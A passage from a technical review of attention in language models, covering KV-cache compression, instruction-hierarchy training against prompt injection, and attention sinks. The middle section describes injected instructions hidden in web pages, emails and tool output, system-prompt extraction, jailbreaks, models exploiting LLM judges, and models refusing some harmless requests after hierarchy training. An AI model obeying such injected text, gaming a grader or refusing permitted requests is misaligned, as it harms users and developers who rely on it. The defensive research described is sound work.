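Shijo and Yoshihama built a method called FAS-KV on this direction. It deletes tokens from the cache before the model receives the question, so it can't choose which to keep by their relevance to it. With 70 per cent of the context tokens deleted, Qwen3-8B matched its full-cache average on LongBench. On a newer and harder version of the benchmark, its accuracy was 32.4 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent with the full cache.

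FAS-KV also uses the length of each token's value vector, which weakens these results as evidence for the shared direction. With 70 per cent of the tokens deleted, the direction and the value length each scored 46.1 on LongBench when used alone, and 47.6 when combined. On RULER, a set of synthetic tests, the direction alone scored 58.2, the value length alone 76.0 and the combination 78.0.

Results on individual RULER tasks show where a fixed ranking fails. On a task that asks for the most common words in a long list, the direction alone scored 92.6 and value length scored 82.0. But on one retrieval task, the direction scored only 0.4, while value length scored 71.2. This may be because ordinary queries give little attention to a fact hidden in unrelated text, so a ranking learned from the average query puts the fact near the bottom and the system deletes it before the question arrives.

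### What single queries need

In *RefineKV*, Lian, Zhai and Liu (2026) counted how many of the highest-weighted tokens it took to make up 90 per cent of each query's attention. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 20 Wikipedia segments of 1,024 tokens each and examined all 32 layers. Four query heads share each set of keys in this model, so the researchers counted a token if it was in the top 90 per cent for any of the four.

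On average, a query needed 17.6 per cent of the tokens in the cache. An output computed from those tokens alone differed from the full output by about 10 per cent. But the tokens needed varied so much between queries that together they covered 96.4 per cent of the cache. Lian and colleagues conclude that no fixed subset of tokens can serve all queries.

Lian and colleagues repeated the count without the 64 most recent tokens for each query, because attention to recent tokens could have produced this result on its own. If every token attends mainly to its neighbours, almost every token will be in some later token's selection. With the recent tokens excluded, a large gap remained between the number of tokens needed for one query and the number needed for all queries together.

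Both papers can be right because one measures an average and the other measures what individual queries need. Suppose a context of 100 tokens is followed by 90 queries. Each query gives 5 per cent of its weight to each of the same ten tokens and 42 per cent to one other token, which is different for every query. It spreads the remaining 8 per cent evenly over the other 89 tokens.

Each query then needs 11 tokens to cover 90 per cent of its weight, and together these selections include every token in the context. Yet the popular tokens have an average weight of 5 per cent, while every other token averages about 0.56 per cent. One fixed ranking captures this difference perfectly. But a system that kept only the ten popular tokens would preserve half of each query's attention and delete the token to which that query assigns the most weight.

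The union also counts a token selected for one query the same as a token selected for every query. If 17.6 per cent of the tokens were selected at random for each query, 17 queries would already cover about 96 per cent of them, and a segment of 1,024 tokens has far more queries than that. The figure of 96.4 per cent therefore means that almost every token is useful to at least one query, but some tokens may still be useful to far more queries than others. The two papers also treat the first tokens differently. Lian and colleagues include them in the count, so when a head gives most of its weight to a sink, few other tokens are needed to reach 90 per cent.

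Their second experiment tested the effect of a fixed selection more directly, by measuring how well the model predicted Wikipedia text when it could read only part of its cache. Choosing the highest-weight tokens afresh for each query gave better predictions, for the same amount of reading, than H2O and two other methods that don't select tokens for the current query. This selection is impractical because finding the highest weights requires reading every key. RefineKV approximates it by keeping the whole cache and storing a short summary of each block of tokens. It reads a block in full only when the summary might give a misleading result for the current query.

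How much a fixed selection loses also depends on the text. Chari and Van Durme (2025), in *Compactor*, point out that a string of random identifiers can hardly be shortened, while a series of worked examples often can. They also object to ranking tokens by attention alone, because a key that few queries match may carry information found nowhere else. Their method adds a second score, statistical leverage, which is high for keys that point in directions few other keys share. With both scores, it matched competing methods while keeping half as many tokens.

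Attention can also reach a token indirectly. Kim and Park treat attention weights as links between tokens and apply PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. A token gets a high score if tokens with high scores attend to it. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, these scores predicted which tokens would receive attention later better than direct attention did. Deleting tokens with low scores also changed the model's output less than deleting tokens that received little direct attention. However, the scores don't trace the route that information takes, because they follow chains of links within a single layer, where information can pass from one token to another only once.

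### Ranking text by authority

Tokens that many queries attend to are not necessarily the ones a developer wants the model to follow. In a chat system, the developer's standing instructions in the system prompt should take precedence over a document that a user pastes in. Neither the attention formula nor the role markers around each text enforce this precedence, so a model has to learn it in training.

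*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models often gave system prompts the same priority as text from strangers. The OpenAI researchers proposed prioritizing system messages first, then user messages, then the output of tools such as web search. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. If the system prompt describes a car salesman and the user asks for Spanish, the model should speak Spanish. If a web page tells the model to email the conversation to a stranger, the model should answer as if it had not read that instruction.

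Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, rose by more than 30 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely for OpenAI's current order of system, developer, user and tool. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $C_i$ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, counting down from the highest. Then

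$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each role narrows the choices left by the roles above it, and the model ignores an instruction that would leave none. A user's request applies in full if it is compatible with the system prompt, and the model has to process both texts to detect a conflict. Giving every system token more attention would not produce this behaviour.

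The authority of a piece of text also depends on its context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside an organisation. The same email can be plain information in one conversation and imply a request to share those details in another. Because of the causal mask, the keys of a system prompt can't reflect a conflict that arises later in the text, so the model has to detect and resolve it at later tokens.

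Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. A second model wrote the conflicting messages and kept revising them to find ones that worked. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, and robustness against human attackers who adapted their methods rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. The drawbacks were small. In comparisons of ordinary chat answers, the model's share of wins against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 per cent. The score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86 per cent.

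Guo and colleagues graded the responses with code instead of a language model, partly because models can learn to exploit a language model's judgements. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found another problem with such judges. When system and user instructions conflicted, they tended to prefer the response that obeyed the user. On examples drawn from one set of such conflicts, most of the judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used them for training could end up teaching a model to put user instructions above system instructions.

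### Adding the role to every token

Role markers are easy to forge, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, expect the role signal to fade in a long text because only a few tokens carry it. Their method adds a role vector to every token, with separate vectors for system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output.

In the first layer, leaving aside RoPE and the normalisation of vectors, a role vector $r$ changes a token's key from $k_j$ to $k_j + W_K r$, where $W_K$ is the matrix that computes keys. This adds $q_i \cdot W_K r / \sqrt{d_k}$ to the score, which for a given query is the same for every token with that role. If the average query aligned with $W_K r$ for system text, all system tokens would get higher scores from a typical query. The design makes this possible, but training determines whether a head learns to do it or uses the role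 in some other way.

Wu and colleagues tested fine-tuned Llama models with injected text, such as a sentence in a document that tells the model to print the word "hacked". Average robustness rose by as much as 15.75 per cent on one benchmark and 18.68 per cent on a second, which also included several other kinds of attack.

*ASIDE* compares this design with its own 90-degree rotation of data tokens. Its main test inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores high if it follows the instruction in the first case but not in the second. The rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model, over a standard design that used special markers and a written explanation of which part was data.

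This fine-tuning included no attacks, so the change in architecture probably caused the gain. The success rate of attacks hidden in text also fell, from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another.

Adding a role vector, by contrast, brought no consistent improvement in this comparison. *ASIDE* reports that, in deeper layers, the added vector separates instructions from data less well than the rotation does. This appears to conflict with Wu and colleagues' results, but the two teams used different training procedures and baselines, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

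### How reliably models follow the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, while in others an instruction hidden in a tool's output, such as an email or a product description, conflicted with what the user wanted. Reliability varied widely, with overall scores ranging from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent.

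| Model | Followed system over user (%) | Followed user over tool output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

The best models follow the ranking almost every time, so ordinary role markers and training can be enough to produce this behaviour, at least on tests of this kind. But a model can respect the system prompt and still obey instructions hidden in a web page or an email, as Grok 4.20 did. On average, models resisted 80.3 per cent of hidden instructions to disclose information, but only 49.8 per cent of those that tried to change the language, wording or format of the answer.

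Wording also had a large effect. Models followed a rule in 78.3 per cent of direct conflicts with the user when the system prompt only stated it, and in 93.2 per cent when the prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override it. The role was the same in both versions, so models rely partly on how the system prompt describes its own authority.

A system prompt also comes first in the text, so a model that obeys it may be responding to its position instead of its role. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separated these effects. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose. They put the first instruction in the system prompt and the second in the user's message, and compared this with a control condition in which both were in the user's message. The difference in how often a model followed the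 first instruction measures the effect of the system role.

Gemma-4-31B followed the instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt, and gpt-oss-20b 20 points more often. Three of the eight models followed it less often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, 29 points, and followed the system prompt in 10 per cent of conflicts. Gemma-3-27B was almost unaffected, perhaps because its chat format has no system role and puts the developer's text in the user's turn.

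Balp-Straffon and colleagues then applied a simple linear classifier to Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream at the last token before the answer. It predicted which side would win with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for a classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the prompts. The model thus represents the outcome of the conflict before it starts to write, even though its answers usually favour the user.

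In a test with four types of conflict, adding a vector to the residual stream in layer 12 raised obedience to the system prompt from 13 to 53 per cent of coherent answers. The vector was the average of four directions, each fitted to one type of conflict, and none of the four raised obedience as much on its own. The direction that best separated the two outcomes in that layer raised obedience only to 16 per cent, so a direction that predicts the outcome well does not necessarily control it.

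## Attention sinks: high weight on tokens with little content

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many queries although it has little relevance to any of them. The sink is usually the first token of the text. In many models, this is a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which is identical in every text.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives high attention weight though it means or contributes little. A character's name that is relevant to hundreds of later queries would also receive high weight, but it would be a heavy hitter, not a sink. In language models that write from left to right, the sinks are mostly first tokens, punctuation and words with little meaning. In image models they are patches of plain background.

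Researchers saw this pattern before it was called an attention sink. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, they found that heads in BERT, an earlier language model, attended heavily to separator markers and full stops. They suspected a no-op, in which a head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

### How a memory-saving trick exposed them

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studies how to make language models handle conversations longer than the texts they were trained on. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent keys and values in the KV cache, but the models began to produce nonsense once the first tokens dropped out of the cache.

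Dropping a text's first tokens from the cache can greatly raise a model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens between which it is undecided. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. The meaning of those four tokens hardly mattered, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when four line breaks replaced them.

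Models differ in how many of the first tokens they need and in how much losing those tokens harms them. The table gives perplexity for caches of 2,048 tokens (4,096 for Llama-2-7B).

| First tokens kept | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.90 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 3,359.95 |
| 1 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 11.88 |
| 2 | 12.12 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 10.51 |
| 4 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 9.59 |
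| 8 | 12.12 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 9.54 |

One token was enough for three of the models, while Llama-2-7B needed about four.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a change in the softmax denominator. Suppose a head gives 80 per cent of its weight to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, and 20 per cent to everything else. Deleting the first token leaves the other scores unchanged but shrinks the denominator to a fifth of its size, so the remaining weights and the head's output grow fivefold. If this happens in most heads, later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training.

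The remedy, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens alongside a sliding window of recent ones. It also numbers tokens by their position in the cache instead of in the text, so the distances between them never exceed those the model was trained on. Perplexity then stayed stable over 4 million tokens. In a continuous stream of easy science questions, Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.4 per cent correctly with StreamingLLM, compared with 0.1 per cent with a plain window. StreamingLLM doesn't lengthen the model's memory, because it discards text that leaves the window, except for those first four tokens.

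The line-break test suggests that a sink depends on position, but whether the token is BOS also matters. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the BOS token with the token in sixteenth place in three models. BOS was still a sink in its new position, and the ordinary token now in first place became one too, although the strength of that second sink varied between models.

Diffusion language models rely less heavily on sinks. They start from masked text and fill it in over many steps, with attention running in both directions. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), their sinks appear, move and vanish from step to step, and masking the strongest ones does only minor harm.

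### The sink rate

A common measure of how widespread sinks are is the sink rate, the share of heads that give the first token an average weight above some threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{i1} > \epsilon\right].$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer and $T$ the number of tokens, and the bracket is 1 if a head passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) normally set $\epsilon$ to 0.3. For comparison, if every token in a 64-token text spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, the first token would have an average weight of about 0.07.

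For the Llama 3.1 models, they raised the threshold to 0.8 and measured attention over the first 64 tokens of 170 varied texts, including emails and chat logs.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3 |

Nearly four in five heads of the largest model are therefore strong sinks. In a typical prompt, almost 80 per cent of all attention in Llama 3.1 405B also goes to the BOS token, but this figure measures the share of attention weight, not the share of heads. Ranking that prompt's tokens by total weight would put BOS first, even though it carries no information about the text.

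The sink rate is a coarse measure because it counts only sinks at the first position and averages over layers. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that removing the BOS token could weaken the sinks in early layers and leave those in later layers intact, and the sink rate would not show this. The paper also notes that in models that mix sliding-window and full-attention layers, only the full-attention layers have a sink at the first position.

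### A head with a default

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, as it is for the "ve" in "I've". Otherwise it attends to BOS. Barbero and colleagues compared the lengths of the value vectors in a short greeting and found that BOS had the shortest and the apostrophe the longest. The head therefore writes a substantial update after an apostrophe, and using BOS as a sink lets it write very little otherwise.

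Softmax alone can produce this "if-else" behaviour. Suppose BOS always scores 5, each of 20 ordinary tokens scores 0 and an apostrophe scores 10. BOS gets 88 per cent of the weight when there is no apostrophe, but when there is one, the apostrophe gets 99 per cent. If the value vector of BOS has length 0.1 and that of the apostrophe has length 5, BOS contributes a vector of length 0.09 in the first case, and the apostrophe contributes one of length almost 5 in the second. BOS serves as a default, so its large weight means that the token the head responds to is absent.

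This kind of default requires the queries to have something in common. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) found a likely source of this similarity. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, the cosine similarity between the vector at BOS and that of every other token measured was zero or negative. The other tokens' vectors all point at least slightly away from it, and a head's matrices can turn that shared tendency into a high score for BOS.

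According to *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026), the key matrix separates the sink's vector from those of ordinary tokens, the query matrix points queries towards it, and the value matrix maps it to nearly zero. The sink's key relies on components that RoPE's rotation barely changes.

A sink's key vector can have a very small norm and still matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that process sound and video as well as text. Setting the dominant entry of the sink keys to zero greatly reduced the attention the sinks received and lowered scores on two audiovisual tests.

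In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high weight on the first token always marks an idle head, using 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They used 12 measures to pick out heads that looked inactive on a given input, set those heads' outputs to zero, and checked accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

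Selecting heads by their average weight on the first token made it possible to remove 4.6 per cent of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. Using the best other measure for each model raised the average to 12.2 per cent. The most reliable measure was the length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, 1.5 per cent of heads could be removed using first-token weight and 19.5 per cent using the best alternative. In three of the 14 models, first-token weight did slightly better than any alternative.

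Weight on the first token fails as a test of whether a head is useful. A head can produce almost nothing without a sink at the first position, by spreading its attention over several tokens with tiny values. A head that mostly attends to the sink may also do essential work at a few tokens. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues switched off a selected head for the whole input, so they would have lost the apostrophe head's one useful update along with its many empty ones. This may partly explain why sinks are so much more common than heads that a model can do without.

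### Whether sinks protect tokens from blending

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks absorb unused weight and also protect the model against what they call over-mixing. A head's output is a weighted average of values, and averaging makes vectors more alike. Over many layers and a long context, the vectors of different tokens could become too similar for later layers to distinguish.

Their argument starts from a measure of mixing: how much the final vector of a token $t$ changes when the initial vector of an earlier token $s$ changes slightly. They prove an upper limit on this sensitivity, which in the notation used here is

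$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_t^{(L)}}{\partial x_s^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} a^{(L)}_{t k_{L-1}} \cdots a^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, a^{(1)}_{k_1 s}.$$

The number $a^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in layer $\ell$, summed over the heads, plus a fixed amount when $i = j$ because the residual stream carries each token forward. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. The sum runs over every path a change at $s$ could take to $t$, passing through one token per layer.

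A BOS token at the start of a sequence attends only to itself, so it can't carry information from one token to another. Any weight that heads give to BOS is therefore unavailable to the routes between other tokens. If every head gives BOS 80 per cent, the other tokens share 20 per cent at each step, and a route that moves between tokens twice has at most 4 per cent of the weight it could otherwise have had. The idea still needed a test, because the proof treats the attention weights as independent of the values, and a lower maximum doesn't guarantee that actual mixing falls.

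The researchers gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed one word, calling him the "best" writer in the English language instead of the "greatest". They compared every token's vector at every layer before and after the change. The effect stayed fairly contained when the BOS token was present but reached the other tokens much more strongly when it was absent. Attention in the heads they plotted was also more evenly spread without the BOS token.

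The result fits the theory, but deleting BOS may do more than remove a sink. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always in first place, deleting it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the models practically stopped working. If Gemma depends on BOS to a similar degree, some of the extra spread could come from a general breakdown of the model rather than from the loss of the sink. The comparison is also based on a single word in a single paragraph.

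The account also implies that sinks should be more common in larger models, which have more layers in which tokens can blend, and in models trained on longer contexts, which contain more tokens to blend. The Llama 3.1 figures do rise with model size. To test context length, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on contexts of 128 to 2,048 tokens, keeping the total amount of text the same. Sinks were almost absent at the shortest length and much more common at the longer ones, while the prediction losses were comparable.

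Súkeník and colleagues accept that blending is a danger but show that a token can protect against it by attending to itself instead of a sink. They call this diagonal attention, because the weights lie on the diagonal of the table of queries and keys. It stops communication between tokens just as a sink does, but the head still writes an update based on the token's own value. In GPT-2 medium, 6 per cent of heads put at least 40 per cent of their weight on the diagonal, compared with 9.5 per cent in Gemma 7B and 0.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama heads make up more than a tenth of the heads in that model that aren't sinks.

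They also show mathematically that spreading attention widely doesn't have to make tokens more alike, since the value and output matrices can push tokens apart while attention pulls them together. This rarely happened in the four trained models they tested. When they replaced the actual attention weights with uniform ones, the tokens' vectors became markedly more similar. So models seem to need some way to limit communication between tokens, but that need alone can't explain why they so often use sinks to do this.

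A sink also lets a head switch off completely. Súkeník and colleagues prove, under conditions that largely hold in the models they measured, that a head can output exactly zero for a token only by giving all its weight to a sink with a zero value. A sink is often easier to encode in the query and key matrices than diagonal attention, which requires every token to match itself.

### One pattern, two computations

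A sink appears as a bright vertical stripe on a plot of attention weights with a row for each query and a column for each key. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that the stripe can come from two different computations. One is a no-op, where the sink's value vector is close to zero and the head leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. The other is a broadcast, where the sink's value vector has ordinary length and the head adds the same content to many tokens.

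Their first diagnostic is the length of the sink's value compared with the values of other tokens. A short proof shows why it works. Suppose a sink takes at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight for some group of queries, the head's output for those queries is no longer than $\delta$, and no value in the text is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then the sink's value $v_s$ must satisfy

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

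If a sink takes 90 per cent of a head's attention weight, no value vector is longer than 1, and the head's output is no longer than 0.1, then the sink's value vector can be at most about 0.22 long. A head could in principle produce an output of zero by letting several value vectors cancel, but when nearly all the weight is on one token, the others can cancel it only if its value vector is short.

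The second diagnostic is the stable rank of the updates that a head writes to all the tokens. Stable rank measures how many independent directions the updates cover. It is about 1 if the updates are all multiples of the same vector, and higher if different tokens receive different content. A sink with a tiny value suggests a no-op, while an ordinary value and a stable rank near 1 suggest a broadcast.

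Fesser and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on small models whose task they knew. One model had to output nothing for some tokens and copy the rest, and it learned a sink with a value vector close to zero. Another had to add a transformed copy of one chosen token to every position. It learned a sink with a value vector as long as any other token's, and its updates had a stable rank of about 1.

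In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, the sinks fell into two groups. Those in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones, which suggests a no-op. Those in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and updates with a stable rank near 1.

Interventions confirmed that the two groups behave differently. For the apparent no-ops, zeroing the sink's value changed the model's final representation of the image very little. Giving the sink an ordinary token's value disrupted that representation, and so did blocking attention to the sink, because the other patches then attended to tokens with real content. For the apparent broadcasts, zeroing the value or blocking attention to the sink changed the representation substantially.

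In one intervention, replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from a different image changed the result much less than replacing it with an ordinary value. The sinks tested therefore seem to send out largely the same content for every image, more like a built-in constant than a summary of the picture.

All of this evidence on pretrained models comes from vision transformers, and it may not carry over to language models. Image patches attend in both directions, so a sink can gather information from the whole image before passing it on. In a language model with a causal mask, a BOS token at the start of a text can't attend to the tokens after it. Its vector is therefore the same in every text, and it can only pass on a constant. Only a sink later in the text could carry information about that particular text.

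In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) report that two tokens acted as sinks in one early head of the language model Phi-3 Medium, each for a different stretch of the text. The head added a shared component, which they call a tag, to tokens that attended to the same sink. The tokens still formed separate groups 14 layers later, so the model could use the tags to distinguish parts of a prompt. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the first-token sink mainly switches heads off and that later sinks do the tagging.

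The evidence that the model uses the tags is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compressed Phi-3 Medium by half with three methods, one of which preserved sinks that the other two lost. The three versions did about equally well on questions without worked examples, but the version with the sinks improved more when examples were added. The methods also differ in other ways, so the lost sinks may not explain the difference.

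### Sinks in the middle of a text

Sinks can also form far from the beginning of the text. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 11 model families for tokens that start out normal and become sinks in the middle layers. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, they report these secondary sinks in the Qwen families and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, but found none in Llama 3.1, Code Llama or Mathstral. They don't know why the models differ.

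All the models processed the same 30 solutions to competition mathematics problems. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model produced 75 secondary sinks, all in layer 22, while Qwen3-32B produced 33,727. These counts are based on how closely a token's vector aligns with the BOS vector, not directly on attention weights. Many of the secondary sinks are tokens with little meaning of their own. In Qwen3-14B, line breaks and spaces each made up about 20 per cent of the sinks, and the digit 1 made up 14 per cent.

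In the 14-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward network in layer 22 turns the vectors of the tokens that become secondary sinks towards the BOS vector and makes them far longer. Tokens with longer vectors draw more attention and remain sinks for more layers, ranging from two to 22. Secondary sinks draw less attention than BOS and appear around the depth where the BOS sink is weakest, so they may partly replace it.

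After the change, these tokens have short value vectors, as BOS does. Wong and colleagues leave open how this affects a model's output. But if secondary sinks work as no-ops, a large weight on a digit in a calculation can mean that the head has no information to retrieve, even though the digit looks relevant.

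## Whether sinks come from softmax or from training

Attention sinks occur in almost every language model with softmax attention. The cause could equally be this architecture or the training, because developers train almost all of these models to predict the next token in large amounts of text.

An effect can be architectural in three ways. It may exist before training, when the model's parameters are still random. It may be necessary for any model of that design to solve a certain task, however the model is trained. Or it may disappear when researchers change one component and retrain the model. An effect is learned to the extent that it appears during training and shifts with the data or the objective. The same effect can meet some of these criteria and not others, so evidence that sinks are learned does not rule out an architectural cause.

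If a sink disappears when researchers remove a component from a trained model, that model's sink depended on the component. A model trained without the component might still develop a sink in some other way, so researchers have to retrain to find out.

### Changing the training

For *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained many small models that each differed from a standard model in one respect. The standard model used the Llama 2 design and had about 60 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables. They trained it on 5 billion tokens over 20,000 steps. Its sink rate was 18.2 per cent at the usual threshold of 0.3.

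The sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became stronger as training went on. With a lower learning rate, which makes each step smaller, they emerged later and stayed weaker. No sinks formed when the researchers trained the model for the same number of steps on much less text. The sink rate also depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. It was 15.2 per cent without weight decay and 41.1 per cent at a setting of 0.5. At a setting of 5 it was almost zero, but at that setting the model could hardly predict text.

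The training data influence where the sink forms. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the sink rate rose to 27.0 per cent, so the sink doesn't depend on the token's meaning. When they made the first two tokens random, the sink moved to the second position, where the rate was 14.1 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent at the first. When every sequence had the same token in the second or third position, the sink formed on that token instead.

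The training objective can matter even more. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares two ways of training the same eight-layer softmax model on the same data. Models trained to predict the token at every position gave the first token 31.6 per cent of their attention on average, compared with 4.9 per cent for models trained only to answer a question at the end. Both recalled the answer about equally often (32.0 and 33.3 per cent of cases, respectively), so the sink didn't help with retrieval.

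Training a head on every position doesn't guarantee a sink, even though the head must then produce a suitable output where it has nothing to add. In the three runs with the full objective, which differed only in their random seed, the first token received 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 per cent of the attention, so one run largely avoided the sink.

### Changing a component

Sinks still formed after most of the architectural changes that Gu and colleagues made. They formed under six different treatments of position, including one that gave the model no explicit information about position, where the sink rate was 20.4 per cent. They also formed when the normalisation step was moved within each layer, the feed-forward network's activation function was changed or the arrangement of heads was varied. Very short attention windows, however, prevented them.

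Dropping the rule that attention weights sum to one mattered most. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. To separate the effect of the sigmoid from that of dropping the rule, they also trained a model that divided the sigmoid outputs by their total, so the weights again summed to one.

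| Attention function | Weights sum to one | Sink rate (%) | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4 | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the total | Yes | 30.2 | 3.74 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether they divide the attention weights by their total, and only the model that divides them has sinks. (The researchers also divided the other model's weights by their total, but only to measure its sink rate.) The result held in models with 1 billion parameters, where the sink rate was 45.1 per cent with softmax and 2.5 per cent with the plain sigmoid. The sigmoid model predicted text slightly worse at this size, with a loss of 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax.

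Sinks are learned, since they appear during training and move with the data, but they also depend on a specific architectural rule. These experiments can't establish whether a softmax model could have learned to perform the same function without a sink.

### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) answers this question for one artificial task. Each sequence begins with a BOS token and contains one trigger at a random position. One coordinate of a token's vector marks BOS, another marks the trigger, and a third marks all other tokens. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except in BOS, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all tokens after BOS, including the trigger. At every other position, it has to output zero.

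Ran-Milo's argument for a model with a single attention head rests on these premises:

1. The head's weights sum to one at every position.
2. The head must output almost exactly zero at every position except the trigger.
3. The values of the content tokens must preserve their content, because the head needs it to compute the average at the trigger.
4. A token has the same value whichever query attends to it, so its value can't be informative for the trigger and zero for everyone else.
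5. BOS has no content to preserve, so its value can be zero.

A non-trigger token has to place its full weight somewhere. If it places much of it on content tokens, their values end up in the output, which should be zero. The weight must therefore go to BOS. In the notation used here, the theorem states that for any small numbers $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every one-layer softmax model with a worst-case error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

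$$\Pr\big[\alpha_{i1} \ge 1-\epsilon \ \text{ at every non-trigger position } i\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta .$$

The nearer the model comes to solving the task, the nearer the weight on BOS must come to 1.

The proof must also rule out several large values cancelling. It does this using very short sequences, where a content token has almost nothing to cancel against. Adding more tokens can only reduce an existing token's weight, so the limits found there carry over to longer sequences. If a head regularly puts 10 per cent of its weight on content tokens at positions where it should output zero, the values of those tokens must therefore be close to zero. Two of these tokens, $z$ and $z'$, differ clearly in one content coordinate. When each is placed between BOS and a trigger, the two correct averages differ by half of $z - z'$, but the head can't reproduce this difference because both tokens' values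 are close to zero. The trigger's value can change the output along only one direction, which isn't enough to make up for this.

Ran-Milo proves a much weaker result for models with several layers. If the trigger is in third place or later, with high probability at least one layer has a sink at one or more of the non-trigger positions after BOS. This could be any layer, and the others may have no sink. A trained model with four layers of four heads each solved the task even though one head in its last layer gave BOS almost no attention.

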